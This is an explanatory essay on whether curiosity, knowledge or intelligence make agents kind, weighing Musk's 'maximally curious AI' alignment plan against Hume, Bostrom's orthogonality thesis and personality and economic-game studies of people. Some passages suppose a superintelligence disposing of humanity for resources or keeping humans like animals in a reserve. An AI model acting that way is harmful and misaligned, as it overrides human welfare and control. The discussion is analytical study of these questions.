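# Does greater knowledge or curiosity make agents kinder? Evidence from human populations

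## The claim that curious or knowledgeable agents will be kind

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether knowledge makes people good. Psychologists and economists have since tried to measure the link with surveys, laboratory games and population records. The question now also matters to people who build artificial intelligence, because some of them expect that an AI whose main goal is to understand the world will be kind to humans. Kindness, or benevolence, means benefiting others out of concern for them, without expecting to gain from it.

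Elon Musk has made the best-known version of this claim. In July 2023, the month he launched the AI company xAI, he said in a public talk that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Shin reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (2023). He reasoned that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He added that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system put together are probably less interesting than we are.

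Musk also explained why he preferred curiosity to moral rules, in remarks that Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk said that anyone who programs morality into a machine has to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that a machine with a detailed model of good conduct would thereby have a model of bad conduct and might switch to it. Alexander objects that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies.

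Musk has continued to make this claim. In July 2026, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), he said that the most important thing for AI safety is for the AI to be maximally truth-seeking and curious, and that if it is, "I think it will foster humanity". On Walter Isaacson's podcast in October, according to the condensed Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he argued that a human society spreading across several planets would be far richer in information, and far more worth studying, than a dead universe. He doesn't claim this is guaranteed, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that these were probabilities and that trying was better than not trying.

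There are at least three arguments that curious or knowledgeable agents will be kind, including Musk's. They rest on different premises, so a study of people that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

### From curiosity to preservation

The interview with Patel contains Musk's fullest argument. Its steps are roughly these:

1. The AI wants to understand the universe for its own sake.
2. Understanding requires minds, so the AI wants more intelligence in the universe, and more kinds of it.
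3. Humans are one of those kinds, and what becomes of them is among the things a curious mind would want to see.
4. Eliminating humanity would gain the AI very little, perhaps a few more robots or solar cells, and would destroy the information that humanity carries.
5. So the AI keeps humanity in existence and helps it to grow.

The main difficulty is in step 4. Musk compared humanity with rocks, arguing that Earth is more interesting than Mars. Patel objected that the AI would be choosing between humans and whatever else it could make out of the same matter, some of which might be more interesting than humans. Musk replied that variety counts as well as quantity, and that a slightly larger number of identical robots adds almost nothing. But the robots need not be identical, and Patel suggested that an AI could build a million different varieties, leave the humans on Earth and give the robots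 their own star systems.

Even if a curious agent would keep humans alive, it doesn't follow that they would live well. Patel pointed out that people are also trying to understand the universe, yet they have not been expanding the range of the chimpanzee. Musk replied that people have set up protected zones for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. By October he was using the comparison himself. In 虎嗅网's translation, he expects a superintelligence to treat humans much as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, marking out a boundary and otherwise watching from a distance. This supports preservation more than kindness, because a reserve can keep a species going without committing the keeper to relieve any particular animal's pain, and a keeper who is curious about pain has a reason to cause some.

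Musk also proposes giving AI a concern for humans directly, which is different from expecting that concern to grow out of curiosity. He told Patel that he would remind Grok, the company's chatbot, to expand human consciousness. In a December 2026 interview with the magazine *Tablet*, which 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) also condenses, he said it was a good idea to have AI maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole.

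The closest human evidence on this route comes from personality studies, which measure how curious people treat those around them, and from historical records of how investigators have treated the people they studied. Patel appealed to history, saying that Soviet and Nazi physicists discovered new physics, and so must have been truth-seeking in that one respect, yet no one wishes they had had more power. Musk replied that a scientist stuck in a system he cannot escape will do his physics within it. That may be a fair defence of some of the scientists, but in making it Musk grants that rigour in physics does not determine how the physics is used.

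### From knowledge to moral insight

An agent that learns a great deal about the world might also learn how it ought to treat others, and act accordingly. This requires that inquiry can discover something about right conduct, that an agent that learns a lot in general will discover it, and that the discovery will motivate the agent to act on it.

In Plato's dialogue *Protagoras*, Socrates defends an extreme version of the last premise. He argues that people who know what is best never do something else because pleasure or fear overcomes them, though most people think this happens. His argument assumes that the good and the pleasant are the same. If so, a man who knowingly takes the worse option because "pleasure overcame him" would be choosing less pleasure over more because of pleasure, which is absurd. It makes more sense to say that he misjudged the amounts, as people misjudge sizes when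 near objects look larger than distant ones. He lacked an art of measurement, which is a kind of knowledge. Socrates concludes that nobody willingly pursues what he believes to be bad.

In that argument, "bad" means bad for the person choosing, so on its own, a perfect art of measurement would make people prudent egoists. The argument leads to kindness only if wronging others also harms the wrongdoer, which Plato has Socrates argue in another dialogue, the *Gorgias*.

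*The Expanding Circle* (1981), by the moral philosopher Peter Singer, argues that reasoning can widen people's concern for others, whether or not virtue benefits the virtuous. Singer begins with the altruism that evolution can explain, which is towards kin, people who return favours and, to some degree, one's own group. Members of a group have to justify their conduct to each other, and "It benefits me" convinces nobody else, so they learn to give reasons that others could accept from their own position. But someone who has accepted that his own interests count for no more than his neighbour's will have trouble explaining why a foreigner's should count for less. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because a person who steps on may not be able to choose in advance where to get off. On his account, this is how concern has spread from family and tribe to nation, to humanity and, for some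 people, to animals.

It is harder to explain why anyone should act on the conclusion. Singer relies in part on the discomfort people feel when their conduct doesn't match their beliefs. That is a plausible motive, but it is one humans happen to have, and its strength presumably varies.

Researchers can test some of these premises separately in people. Schooling reforms, and experiments that give people facts or make them think for longer, can show whether learning changes how people treat others. Comparing ethics professors with professors in other fields can help show whether insight leads to action, since few people have spent more time thinking about what they ought to do. If ethics professors behave no better, either their thinking has given them no extra insight or the insight does little to change their behavior.

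### From intelligence to cooperation

The remaining argument relies on self-interest and does not require the agent to discover moral truths. A clever agent with goals of its own sees that other agents can help or hinder it, that it will meet them again, and that they will remember how it treated them. It therefore treats them well to further its own goals.

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in economics, shows when the reasoning works. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round defection pays more whatever the other player does. Now let there be a probability *p* that each round is followed by another, and let the other player cooperate until the first betrayal and never afterwards. Steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − *p*) points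 on average. Defecting at once earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one, or 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well when

3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/2.

So a selfish player who can do this sum will cooperate if the chance of another meeting is at least 50%, while one who can't may take the 5 points and regret it. This is a reason to expect intelligent people to cooperate more. But if the other player cannot retaliate, or the meeting is the last, defecting earns more points, and a more capable player will notice this sooner.

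Laboratory games can separate kindness from self-interest. Players who cooperate only when the game repeats may be calculating what they will get back. Giving money to an anonymous stranger they will never meet again is better evidence of kindness, because they have nothing obvious to gain by it.

### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that knowledge alone cannot motivate anyone. Through reason we can learn what is true and what causes what, but this knowledge gives us no motive unless we already want or fear something. Reason, he wrote, "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On this view, a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched makes no error of reasoning. Hume traced kindness to sympathy, our tendency to feel some of what other people feel.

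Hume's view allows for a link between knowledge and kindness in people, because most people have some sympathy and knowledge can direct it. Someone who cares about distant children may buy mosquito nets after learning that a cheap net protects a child from malaria, but the same fact would not move someone who doesn't care. A Humean can therefore accept a finding that educated people give more, and will expect the same education to make a cruel person more effective at cruelty. A defender of Socrates can also accommodate the opposite finding, by insisting that the learned wrongdoer never really *knew* that he was doing wrong. No study can refute that reply unless someone specifies beforehand what counts as knowing.

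In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who works on the long-term risks of AI, argues that for minds in general, almost any level of intelligence can in principle go together with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He sees no contradiction in an agent that has enormous skill of this kind and uses all of it to make paperclips. Hume's theory of motivation would support the thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it. Even if some moral truths would move any fully reasonable being, an agent might be superb at planning and lack whatever it takes to respond to them.

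Bostrom's paper also warns that even strong curiosity reveals little about what else an agent wants. Knowledge is useful for nearly every final goal, so nearly every capable agent has some reason to seek it.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, so human data can provide only limited evidence for or against it. Correlations describe how traits go together in an actual population, and humans represent only a narrow range of minds. They share an evolutionary history, depend on one another from birth, and mostly grow up among people who punish cruelty. Even if intelligence and kindness were very closely correlated in humans, a mind with a different origin could still combine great intelligence with indifference. Finding no correlation would not establish that *every* combination is possible. A single brilliant and cruel person does show that one such combination can exist,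 which is a small part of what Bostrom asserts. Human studies are better suited to testing whether knowing more, or wanting to know more, tends to make people kinder, and if so, how.

### What counts as knowing, and as kindness

"Knowledgeable" can mean several things that researchers measure separately. Cognitive ability, or intelligence, is what tests of reasoning, verbal and spatial skill measure in common. Knowledge is what a person has learned, and someone of average ability may know a great deal about cattle or contract law. Training is a course of instruction a person has taken, however much they learned from it. A study of economics students is a study of training, and its results can be misleading if people who choose economics already differed from other students before they started.

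Curiosity is the desire for new information for its own sake. Psychologists measure it as a lasting trait, usually with a questionnaire, or as a passing state, for instance while someone waits for the answer to a quiz question. They also distinguish interest curiosity, which comes from the pleasure of exploring, from deprivation curiosity, which comes from discomfort at not knowing. Many studies measure only openness to experience, a broad personality trait that includes curiosity, imagination, and a love of art and new ideas, so their results may reflect a love of art as much as curiosity.

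Prosocial behaviour, kindness and honesty are also different things. Prosocial behaviour is any action that benefits others, whatever the motive. It includes helping, such as giving money or time, and cooperation, where each party gives something up or takes a risk for a joint gain. Kindness is the part of prosocial behaviour that comes from concern for others. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from what people do when they have nothing to gain. Honesty isn't always kind, since people can tell the truth to hurt someone or lie to spare someone's feelings. Personality researchers measure a trait called honesty-humility, an unwillingness to exploit or deceive others even when one could get away with it. Among scientists, the corresponding behaviour is research misconduct, which means fabricating or falsifying data or plagiarising, along with lesser breaches known as questionable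 research practices, such as leaving out unwelcome results.

These distinctions matter because readers can easily mistake a finding about one pair of measures for a finding about another. For example, if a study found that clever people cheat less in a laboratory task, it would not show that curious people are generous.

### Reading the statistics

A small invented example covers most of the statistics such studies use. Eight people take an intelligence test. Each then receives ten coins and may give any number of them to a stranger.

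| Household | Test score | Coins given by the two people with that score |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer | 79 | 2 and 4 |
| Poorer | 97 | 2 and 4 |
| Richer | 103 | 4 and 6 |
| Richer | 121 | 4 and 6 |

The average score is 100 and the average gift is 4 coins. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. It is calculated by squaring each person's distance from the average, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The standard deviation of the test scores is 15 points, which is what IQ scales are designed to have. The standard deviation of the gifts is about 1.4 coins.

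A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two quantities vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. We calculate it by expressing each person's score and gift in standard deviations above or below the average, multiplying the two figures, and averaging the products over all eight people. Here *r* = 0.57, so a person who scores one standard deviation higher gives on average 0.57 of a standard deviation more, or 0.8 of a coin.

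Correlations between psychological traits and behaviour are often much weaker than that. When both measures follow a bell curve and *r* is 0.1, someone with an above-average score on one has about a 53% chance of being above average on the other. At *r* = 0.3, the chance is about 60%. A correlation of this size can be real and matter across a whole population, but be nearly useless for predicting how a particular person will behave.

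The correlation in this example comes entirely from household wealth, which goes with both higher scores and larger gifts. Among the poorer households, people who scored 97 gave exactly as much as people who scored 79, and among the richer ones the higher scorers also gave no more than the lower scorers. Wealth is a confounder, a third factor that influences both measures and so links them. Researchers can compare people of similar wealth, as the table allows, but they can adjust only for confounders they have thought of and measured. An experiment deals with the problem more thoroughly because, if chance decides who receives extra teaching, the groups will not differ systematically in wealth or anything else beforehand.

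Eight people are too few for a reliable result, so researchers also carry out meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies. Suppose that two larger studies found correlations of 0.05 among 400 people and 0.15 among 600. Weighting all three results by number of participants gives a pooled correlation of about 0.11, which the 0.57 from the smallest study barely affects. Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct for a confounder that all the studies share, and the pooled figure will be too high if researchers have left disappointing results unpublished.

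## Personality studies of curious people

The simplest way to find out whether curious people treat others well is to measure curiosity and treatment of others in the same people. Psychologists have done this mostly with questionnaires and diaries, and sometimes by observing what people do when given money, a chance to cheat, or a button that blasts noise into someone else's headphones.

### How psychologists measure curiosity

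Almost all of this research relies on people's descriptions of themselves. On one common questionnaire, the Curiosity and Exploration Inventory-II, people rate from 1 to 5 how well each of ten statements describes them. Five are about seeking knowledge and experience, such as "I actively seek as much information as I can in new situations". The other five are about welcoming novelty and uncertainty, such as "Everywhere I go, I am out looking for new things or experiences". A high score may reflect either tendency or both.

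Later questionnaires separate more kinds of curiosity. The revised Five-Dimensional Curiosity Scale has six facets despite its name, because its developers split social curiosity in two. Joyous exploration is pleasure in learning, and deprivation sensitivity is the discomfort of an unsolved problem. Stress tolerance is willingness to accept the anxiety that new things cause, and thrill seeking is willingness to take risks for intense experiences. Overt social curiosity means asking people about themselves, while covert social curiosity means finding out about them by watching, listening in and gossiping. Someone who interviews refugees and someone who reads a flatmate's letters could both score high on social curiosity, but on different facets.

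Many studies measure openness to experience but don't measure curiosity separately. In *Curiosity Protects Against Interpersonal Aggression*, Kashdan, DeWall and colleagues (2013) report that the two traits correlated at 0.30 to 0.50 in earlier research. Squaring those figures shows that the traits share 9% to 25% of their variation, so a result about openness is fairly weak evidence about curiosity. Kashdan and colleagues argue that this matters especially for studies of conflict, since some aspects of openness, such as a taste for poetry, have little to do with how someone behaves in a quarrel.

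### Curiosity and aggression

Kashdan's team expected curious people to be less aggressive when provoked. They reasoned that a curious person is more likely to see a quarrel as a challenge than as a threat, and will want to know why the other person behaved that way. They tested this in four studies of university students.

In the first study, 64 students, 48 of them women, filled in the ten-item curiosity questionnaire online. They then read a list of 20 things a romantic partner might do, such as ridiculing them, and rated how likely they would be to respond with physical aggression. The correlation with curiosity was −0.27, so the more curious students reported less aggressive inclinations. The p-value was 0.03, meaning that if there were no link, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 3% of the time. With so few people, the size of the link is very uncertain,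 and the data are compatible with a correlation anywhere from about −0.03 to −0.48. The link remained after adjustment for narcissism, loneliness and mindfulness. But the more curious students also tended to be more narcissistic (*r* = 0.41), and narcissism was associated with *more* aggression.

The second study followed 150 students for 25 days. Three evenings a week, they rated how curious they had been that day and how far they agreed with statements such as "Given enough provocation today, I might hit another person". When students had been more curious than was usual for them, they reported slightly weaker aggressive tendencies in their next entry, one to three days later (p = 0.04). Aggressive tendencies did not significantly predict later curiosity (p = 0.19). Kashdan and colleagues take this as support for the view that curiosity reduces aggression and not the reverse. The order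 of events is some evidence for this view, but p-values of 0.04 and 0.19 are weak evidence that the two directions differ. A quiet week with plenty of sleep might also make a student more curious first and improve their temper soon after.

The third study came closer to measuring how people respond to real provocation. For two weeks, 110 students logged every face-to-face conversation that lasted at least ten minutes. Someone hurt their feelings in 271 of the 3,796 conversations, and for each of these they rated how true the statement "I said nasty or critical things when I was upset" was of them. More curious students reported less nastiness (p = 0.03), and the link remained barely significant when the analysis included the five main personality traits (p = 0.048). Openness, one of those five traits, did not predict nastiness.

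About three quarters of the hurt came from friends, partners, roommates and relatives. The curious students were significantly more restrained towards these people, but not towards strangers and acquaintances. The estimated effects were −0.75 for close people and −0.43 for the rest, and the second figure is very imprecise because there were few episodes with strangers. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Kashdan and colleagues did not report a direct test of it, so these results don't show that curiosity only helps those close to us.

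Only the fourth study measured aggression as behaviour. In it, 132 students came to the laboratory with their romantic partners, and each couple played 33 rounds of a game. They were told that whoever pressed a button faster could send a burst of white noise through the other's headphones. Players chose the volume, up to 105 decibels, and the length, up to two and a half seconds. Curious players chose milder blasts overall, but the difference was clear in relationships of about six months and absent in those of about three years.

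Kashdan's team attribute this to how much partners still have to learn about each other. Partners in a new relationship have a lot to learn, and hostility would cut that learning short. In a long relationship, they suggest, a curious person may look for novelty elsewhere. If so, curious people are gentler while the other person is still new to them, and this need not involve concern for that person's welfare. The theory fits the fourth study well but the third less well, because strangers have the most to discover about each other. The team's response is that people are most curious about gaps in what they already partly know.

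These findings are uncertain, partly because the studies were small. A researcher needs about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, and each of the four studies had fewer. The p-values in the fourth study also appear to come from one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction and so halve the p-value. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.05 for its main result. The main results of the four studies would then have p-values of 0.03, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.05, which are oddly close to each other and to the conventional cut-off of 0.05. Real effects studied in samples of this size would normally give more varied p-values, with some far below the cut-off and some well above it. Clustering like this can arise when researchers choose among several reasonable analyses and their choices happen to favour the hypothesis. Kashdan and colleagues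 ask for caution until others replicate the work, and for experiments that deliberately raise curiosity.

Even taken at face value, the studies concern restraint under provocation, and none recorded whether curious people helped anyone. The third study found a correlation of 0.03 between curiosity and agreeableness, the personality trait that covers warmth and consideration for others. In a sample of 110, that doesn't rule out a modest link, but it gives no sign that curious people are kinder in general.

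### Curiosity that enjoys and curiosity that itches

A total score may also hide kinds of curiosity that relate to other traits in opposite ways. *Inquisitive but not discerning* (Zedelius, Gross and Schooler, 2022) compared interest curiosity with deprivation curiosity. People high in interest curiosity agree with statements like "I find it fascinating to learn new information". People high in deprivation curiosity say they spend hours on one problem because they "just can't rest without knowing the answer". The two kinds often occur together (correlation about 0.5), so the researchers estimated each one's contribution while holding the other constant.

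Their four online studies, with 2,020 Americans in total, mainly concerned how people handle information, but one measure, intellectual humility, is relevant to how they treat others. Intellectual humility means recognising that one's own beliefs may be wrong, and the longer of the two questionnaires also covers respecting other people's views and not feeling superior to them. On that questionnaire, people high in interest curiosity scored higher in all four studies, while deprivation curiosity predicted lower scores in three. On the shorter questionnaire, which leaves out most of the interpersonal side, deprivation curiosity did not predict scores in three studies and predicted slightly more humility in the other.

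In the first study, one extra point of interest curiosity (enjoyment of learning) on a four-point scale was associated with 0.35 of a point more humility, and one extra point of deprivation curiosity (the need for answers) with 0.15 of a point less. Someone a point higher on both, which is a common combination, would still be about 0.2 of a point humbler. People who can't let a problem go are therefore not necessarily arrogant. The concern is with people who have a strong need for answers but don't much enjoy learning.

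In the last study, Zedelius and colleagues showed people eight true and eight false news headlines. Deprivation curiosity predicted greater belief in the false headlines, but not the true ones, and greater willingness to share the false ones on social media. Interest curiosity predicted neither belief in the false headlines nor willingness to share them. Sharing a falsehood one believes is an honest mistake, but it can still harm friends and relatives. Deprivation curiosity was unrelated to scores on a test of careful thinking, so poor reasoning did not explain the result.

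The same split appears in earlier research on callousness, which Zedelius and colleagues summarise. Deprivation curiosity correlates with the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and mild psychopathic tendencies, whereas interest curiosity has shown links only with desirable traits. People high in deprivation curiosity also report more anxiety, anger and depression. General distress may cause both the need for answers and some of the ill will, in which case the curiosity itself would not be causing that ill will.

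### Openness, honesty and agreeableness in games and cheating tasks

Questionnaires about humility or anger depend on people describing themselves honestly. Economic games have people make real choices, usually with money at stake. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. In the trust game, one player sends money, which is increased before it reaches the other player, who decides how much to send back. In the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the commons dilemma, what is best for each player conflicts with what is best for the group.

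*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) pooled 770 studies that related personality to choices in these six games. The studies covered 51 traits, which did not include curiosity but did include openness, with data from more than 32,000 people. The correlation between openness and prosocial behaviour was 0.06, or 0.07 after adjusting for measurement error in the questionnaires. The margin of error was less than 0.02 either way, and the studies of openness agreed closely. More than half of the effects in the whole meta-analysis came from unpublished data, so selective publication probably hasn't inflated the correlation much.

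A correlation of 0.07 is real but tiny. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone of above-average openness has about a 52% chance of being above average in generosity or cooperation. For honesty-humility, the unwillingness to exploit others, the correlation was 0.20, which gives a chance of about 56%. The correlation for agreeableness was 0.12 or 0.10, depending on which of the two main personality systems the questionnaire used. The Big Five system has openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The newer HEXACO system adds honesty-humility as a sixth trait and defines agreeableness more narrowly, mostly as patience and readiness to forgive.

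Honesty-humility also predicted behaviour better when players had a chance to exploit someone. The correlation was 0.26 in the dictator game and 0.22 for returning money in the trust game, where a selfish player can take what he likes. It was 0.02 for deciding whether to reject an ultimatum offer, where the player can't exploit anyone. Thielmann and colleagues had predicted this pattern from the structure of the games. Their theory predicted links for 33 traits, and openness was not one of them.

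Curiosity could be more strongly linked to generosity than openness as a whole is. Suppose curiosity and openness correlate at 0.4. If the curious part of openness accounts for all of openness's 0.07 correlation with generosity, then curiosity would correlate with generosity at about 0.07 ÷ 0.4, or 0.18, nearly as strongly as honesty-humility does. If curiosity is linked to generosity only because curious people tend to be open, the correlation would be 0.4 × 0.07, or about 0.03. The pooled data are consistent with both possibilities, so researchers would have to give people a curiosity questionnaire before the games to find out which is right.

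Cheating tasks test honesty in a similar way. A participant rolls a die in private and reports whether it showed a particular number, which earns a payment. Nobody can tell whether an individual lied, but researchers can estimate how many did. Let *p* be the chance of really winning and *d* the proportion who would claim the prize whatever they rolled. The proportion claiming it is then

*d* + (1 − *d*)*p*.

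If the chance of winning is one in four and half of the participants claim the prize, then *d* is one third.

*Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed 16 such studies, with 5,002 responses from 4,855 people, and estimated that about 26% were prepared to lie. It reported the effect of each trait as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of cheating change when someone scores one standard deviation higher on the trait. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio below 1 means that people who score higher cheat less. The table lists these odds ratios beside the correlations Thielmann and colleagues found in games.

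| Trait | Correlation with prosocial behaviour in games | Odds ratio for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Agreeableness (Big Five) | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Agreeableness (HEXACO) | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Openness | 0.07 | 0.80 (Big Five), 0.93 (HEXACO) |

Honesty-humility again stands out, with an estimated probability of cheating of 38% for people one standard deviation below the average on this trait and 15% for people one standard deviation above it. Big Five agreeableness seemed to matter too, but its effect disappeared once the analysis included honesty-humility.

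The evidence on openness depends on the questionnaire. With the HEXACO version, which nearly everyone had completed, the data favoured no effect over some effect by about 4.5 to 1. With the Big Five version, which covered only 1,650 responses, the data favoured a small effect by about 2 to 1, or 3.5 to 1 after adjustment for honesty-humility. Heck and colleagues consider evidence of this strength slight. An odds ratio of 0.80 would lower a person's chance of cheating from 26% to about 22%, and an odds ratio of 0.93 would lower it to about 25%.

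Some honesty-humility items ask about stealing or fraud, which may give the scale an unfair advantage in predicting honesty. But Heck and colleagues also analysed the trait's four components separately, and modesty and lack of greed each predicted honesty about as well as the items on fairness did. The link was no weaker in studies that left at least two weeks between the questionnaire and the die roll, so people were probably not just trying to match their earlier answers. The HEXACO openness scale was slightly more reliable than the honesty-humility scale, so worse measurement can't explain why openness predicted honesty only weakly. People can evidently report something about their own character that predicts what they do when nobody can catch them, but it is mostly separate from how open they are.

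### Curiosity about bad people

If curiosity led people towards what is good, they might be more curious about good people than bad ones. Wylie and Gantman (2023) tested something close to this in *People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others*, which reports five experiments with 2,429 participants. They studied what people in general are curious about, whereas the research on aggression and games compares more curious people with less curious ones.

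Their first study used the films and series that Americans watched most on Netflix between November 2021 and March 2022. Participants rated the morality of the main characters in the titles they knew. Leaving aside children's programmes, 59% of the titles had an immoral main character, and titles with less moral main characters tended to be watched for more hours (*r* = −0.13 between morality and hours). All of these titles were already hits, so the result can't show what draws people to Netflix programmes in general.

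In the next two experiments, participants chose which of several strangers to read about. Each stranger had a name and a score that described them as morally good, bad, ambiguous or average. When all four types were on offer, participants picked good and bad people equally often, and both more often than the others. On their first choice, before they had read about anyone, they picked bad people most often. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how curious they were about the person they had picked. Compared with ratings for average people, ratings were 1.24 points higher for bad people, 0.89 higher for ambiguous people and 0.42 higher for good people. But in this experiment, participants found what they read about bad people less satisfying than what they read about average people.

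People also wanted to know different things about bad people than about good ones. In another experiment, participants could either learn what a person had done and experienced or see a picture of the person's face. The odds of choosing the story over the face were about two and a half times as high for a bad person as for a good one. Wylie and Gantman think this interest is useful because people who break moral rules are dangerous and hard to predict, and understanding them helps others avoid or outwit them. If they are right, this curiosity protects the curious person but need not benefit the wrongdoer, and it doesn't require goodwill toward the wrongdoer or the victims.

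One result from these experiments is more favourable to curious people. Need for cognition, or enjoyment of effortful thought, correlates strongly with curiosity, and it had a correlation of 0.32 with how often people said they try to see things from others' points of view. The correlation for morbid curiosity, an interest in violent and unpleasant things, was only 0.18. Seeing another person's point of view can make someone more considerate, but it is equally useful for swindling people. People who are proud of their thinking may also overrate how often they consider others' points of view.

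### What self-reports and correlations leave open

Zedelius and colleagues found evidence of this kind of self-flattery. They asked people how well each of 24 traits described them, how well it described the average person, and how desirable it was. The higher people's interest curiosity, the more highly they rated themselves, relative to the average person, on the traits they found desirable. Most people would also like to be interested in learning. People who rate themselves generously will therefore tend to say they are both curious and humble, or both curious and slow to anger, and the two answers will correlate even if curiosity has no effect on conduct. The first three aggression studies are open to this problem because the same students reported both their curiosity and their aggression. Games, cheating tasks and noise blasts measure conduct directly, but the curiosity scores would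 still come from questionnaires, and people who say they love learning may rarely read a book.

Kashdan and colleagues suggest that secure relationships make people more curious, because people explore more readily when they have someone to fall back on. A secure upbringing may also make people slower to lash out. If so, curious people would be less aggressive on average even if becoming more curious did not make anyone less aggressive. Kindness could also increase curiosity, since considerate people probably have more friends who tell them interesting things. Cognitive ability is another possible confounder because it may correlate with both curiosity and cooperation.

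The questionnaires also measure how much people like finding things out, but not what they would give up for it. Two people who agree equally strongly that learning is fascinating would get the same curiosity score, even if one would stop an inquiry as soon as it began to hurt somebody and the other would carry on. This may seldom matter among ordinary students and online volunteers, because few of them ever have to choose between an answer and another person's welfare.

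## Intelligence in games of cooperation, giving and cheating

Curiosity questionnaires rely on how people describe themselves, but reasoning tests have right answers, so people can't raise their test scores by flattering themselves. Researchers have compared reasoning scores with how people treat others when money is at stake. If clever people behave well, it may be because they care more about others or because they are better at working out when good behaviour benefits them, and these comparisons can help to separate the two explanations.

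### How the games work

In the dictator game, one player decides, just once, how to split a sum of money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. Giving in this game is fairly good evidence of kindness, although some players may give to look decent to the experimenter.

The public goods game measures how much people contribute to something everyone shares. Suppose four players have ten coins each and may put any number of them into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, regardless of who contributed. If everyone puts in everything, each player ends up with 20 coins, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 10. But players get back only half a coin for each coin they put in. If one player keeps all ten coins while the other three contribute all of theirs, that player ends up with 25 and the contributors with 15 each.

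The prisoner's dilemma creates the same conflict between two players. In the repeated version, a computer usually determines at random after each round whether the game continues, so players can't plan to defect in a known last round.

In the most informative experiments on intelligence, each player gets 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the cooperator gets 12. A player who defects on a cooperator gains only 2 points in that round. The loss comes in later rounds, and its size depends on how long the game is likely to last and what the partner does. The table gives the average total for a whole game.

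| Chance of another round | What the partner does | Cooperate until betrayed, then defect | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Cooperates until betrayed | 192 | 125 |
| 0.75 | Always defects | 87 | 100 |
| 0.5 | Cooperates until betrayed | 96 | 75 |
| 0.5 | Always defects | 37 | 50 |

With a 0.75 chance of another round, a game lasts four rounds on average. Two players who keep cooperating each earn 4 × 48 = 192 points. If one player always defects and the other cooperates only until the first defection, the defector earns 50 points in the first round and 25 in each of the next three, or 125 in total. With a 0.5 chance of another round, the average game lasts two rounds, and the totals are 96 and 75. So a selfish player who is sure the partner will cooperate until the first defection and never again should cooperate in both versions.

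Real players aren't sure how their partner will play. Opening with cooperation loses 13 points against a partner who always defects. Against an unforgiving cooperator, it gains 67 points in the longer game and 21 in the shorter one. If *q* is the chance that the partner is an unforgiving cooperator, cooperating in the longer game is worthwhile when 67*q* is at least 13(1 − *q*), which means that *q* has to be at least 16%. In the shorter game *q* has to be at least 38%, so a selfish player needs much more confidence in other people to cooperate when the game will probably end soon.

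### Able groups learn to cooperate

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used this game to test whether groups of more intelligent people cooperate more. Students at the University of Warwick took a Raven test, in which they chose the missing piece of a visual pattern. Two days later they returned to play the game, with high scorers in some sessions and low scorers in others.

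The researchers did not tell the students how the groups had been sorted. When the researchers asked roughly 100 students afterwards, only one or two mentioned intelligence. Each session lasted 45 minutes, and players moved to a new anonymous partner whenever a game ended. Altogether, 792 students took part across all versions of the experiment.

With a 0.75 chance of another round, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates in the first five games. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring groups. Since the gap took around 20 rounds to appear, the high-scoring students evidently weren't more cooperative when they arrived, but became so through playing with each other.

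Proto and colleagues traced much of the gap to one kind of mistake, which is defecting just after both players have cooperated. Defecting then gains 2 points but risks ending cooperation for the rest of the game, and it isn't part of any commonly used strategy. Students did it in about 2.5% of such cases, and those with lower intelligence test scores did it more often. Small differences in this rate add up over repeated rounds. If each player had a 2% chance of making the mistake in every round, a pair would get through ten rounds without one about 67% of the time. At 5%, that falls to about 36%. A player whose partner has defected may also be warier with the next partner.

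The researchers checked this explanation with other games. In the stag hunt, two players get 48 points each if both choose "stag", while a player who chooses "hare" gets 25 whatever the other does. Once both are choosing stag, a player who switches immediately gets fewer points, so neither is tempted to switch. High-scoring and low-scoring groups both started cooperating quickly in this game and kept it up. The groups differed again in a game where a small immediate gain led to a larger loss later.

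Intelligence thus seems to help people weigh a small gain now against a larger loss later, much like the art of measurement Socrates describes in the *Protagoras*. In both cases, the result is prudence, which leads people to treat others well only when they benefit from doing so.

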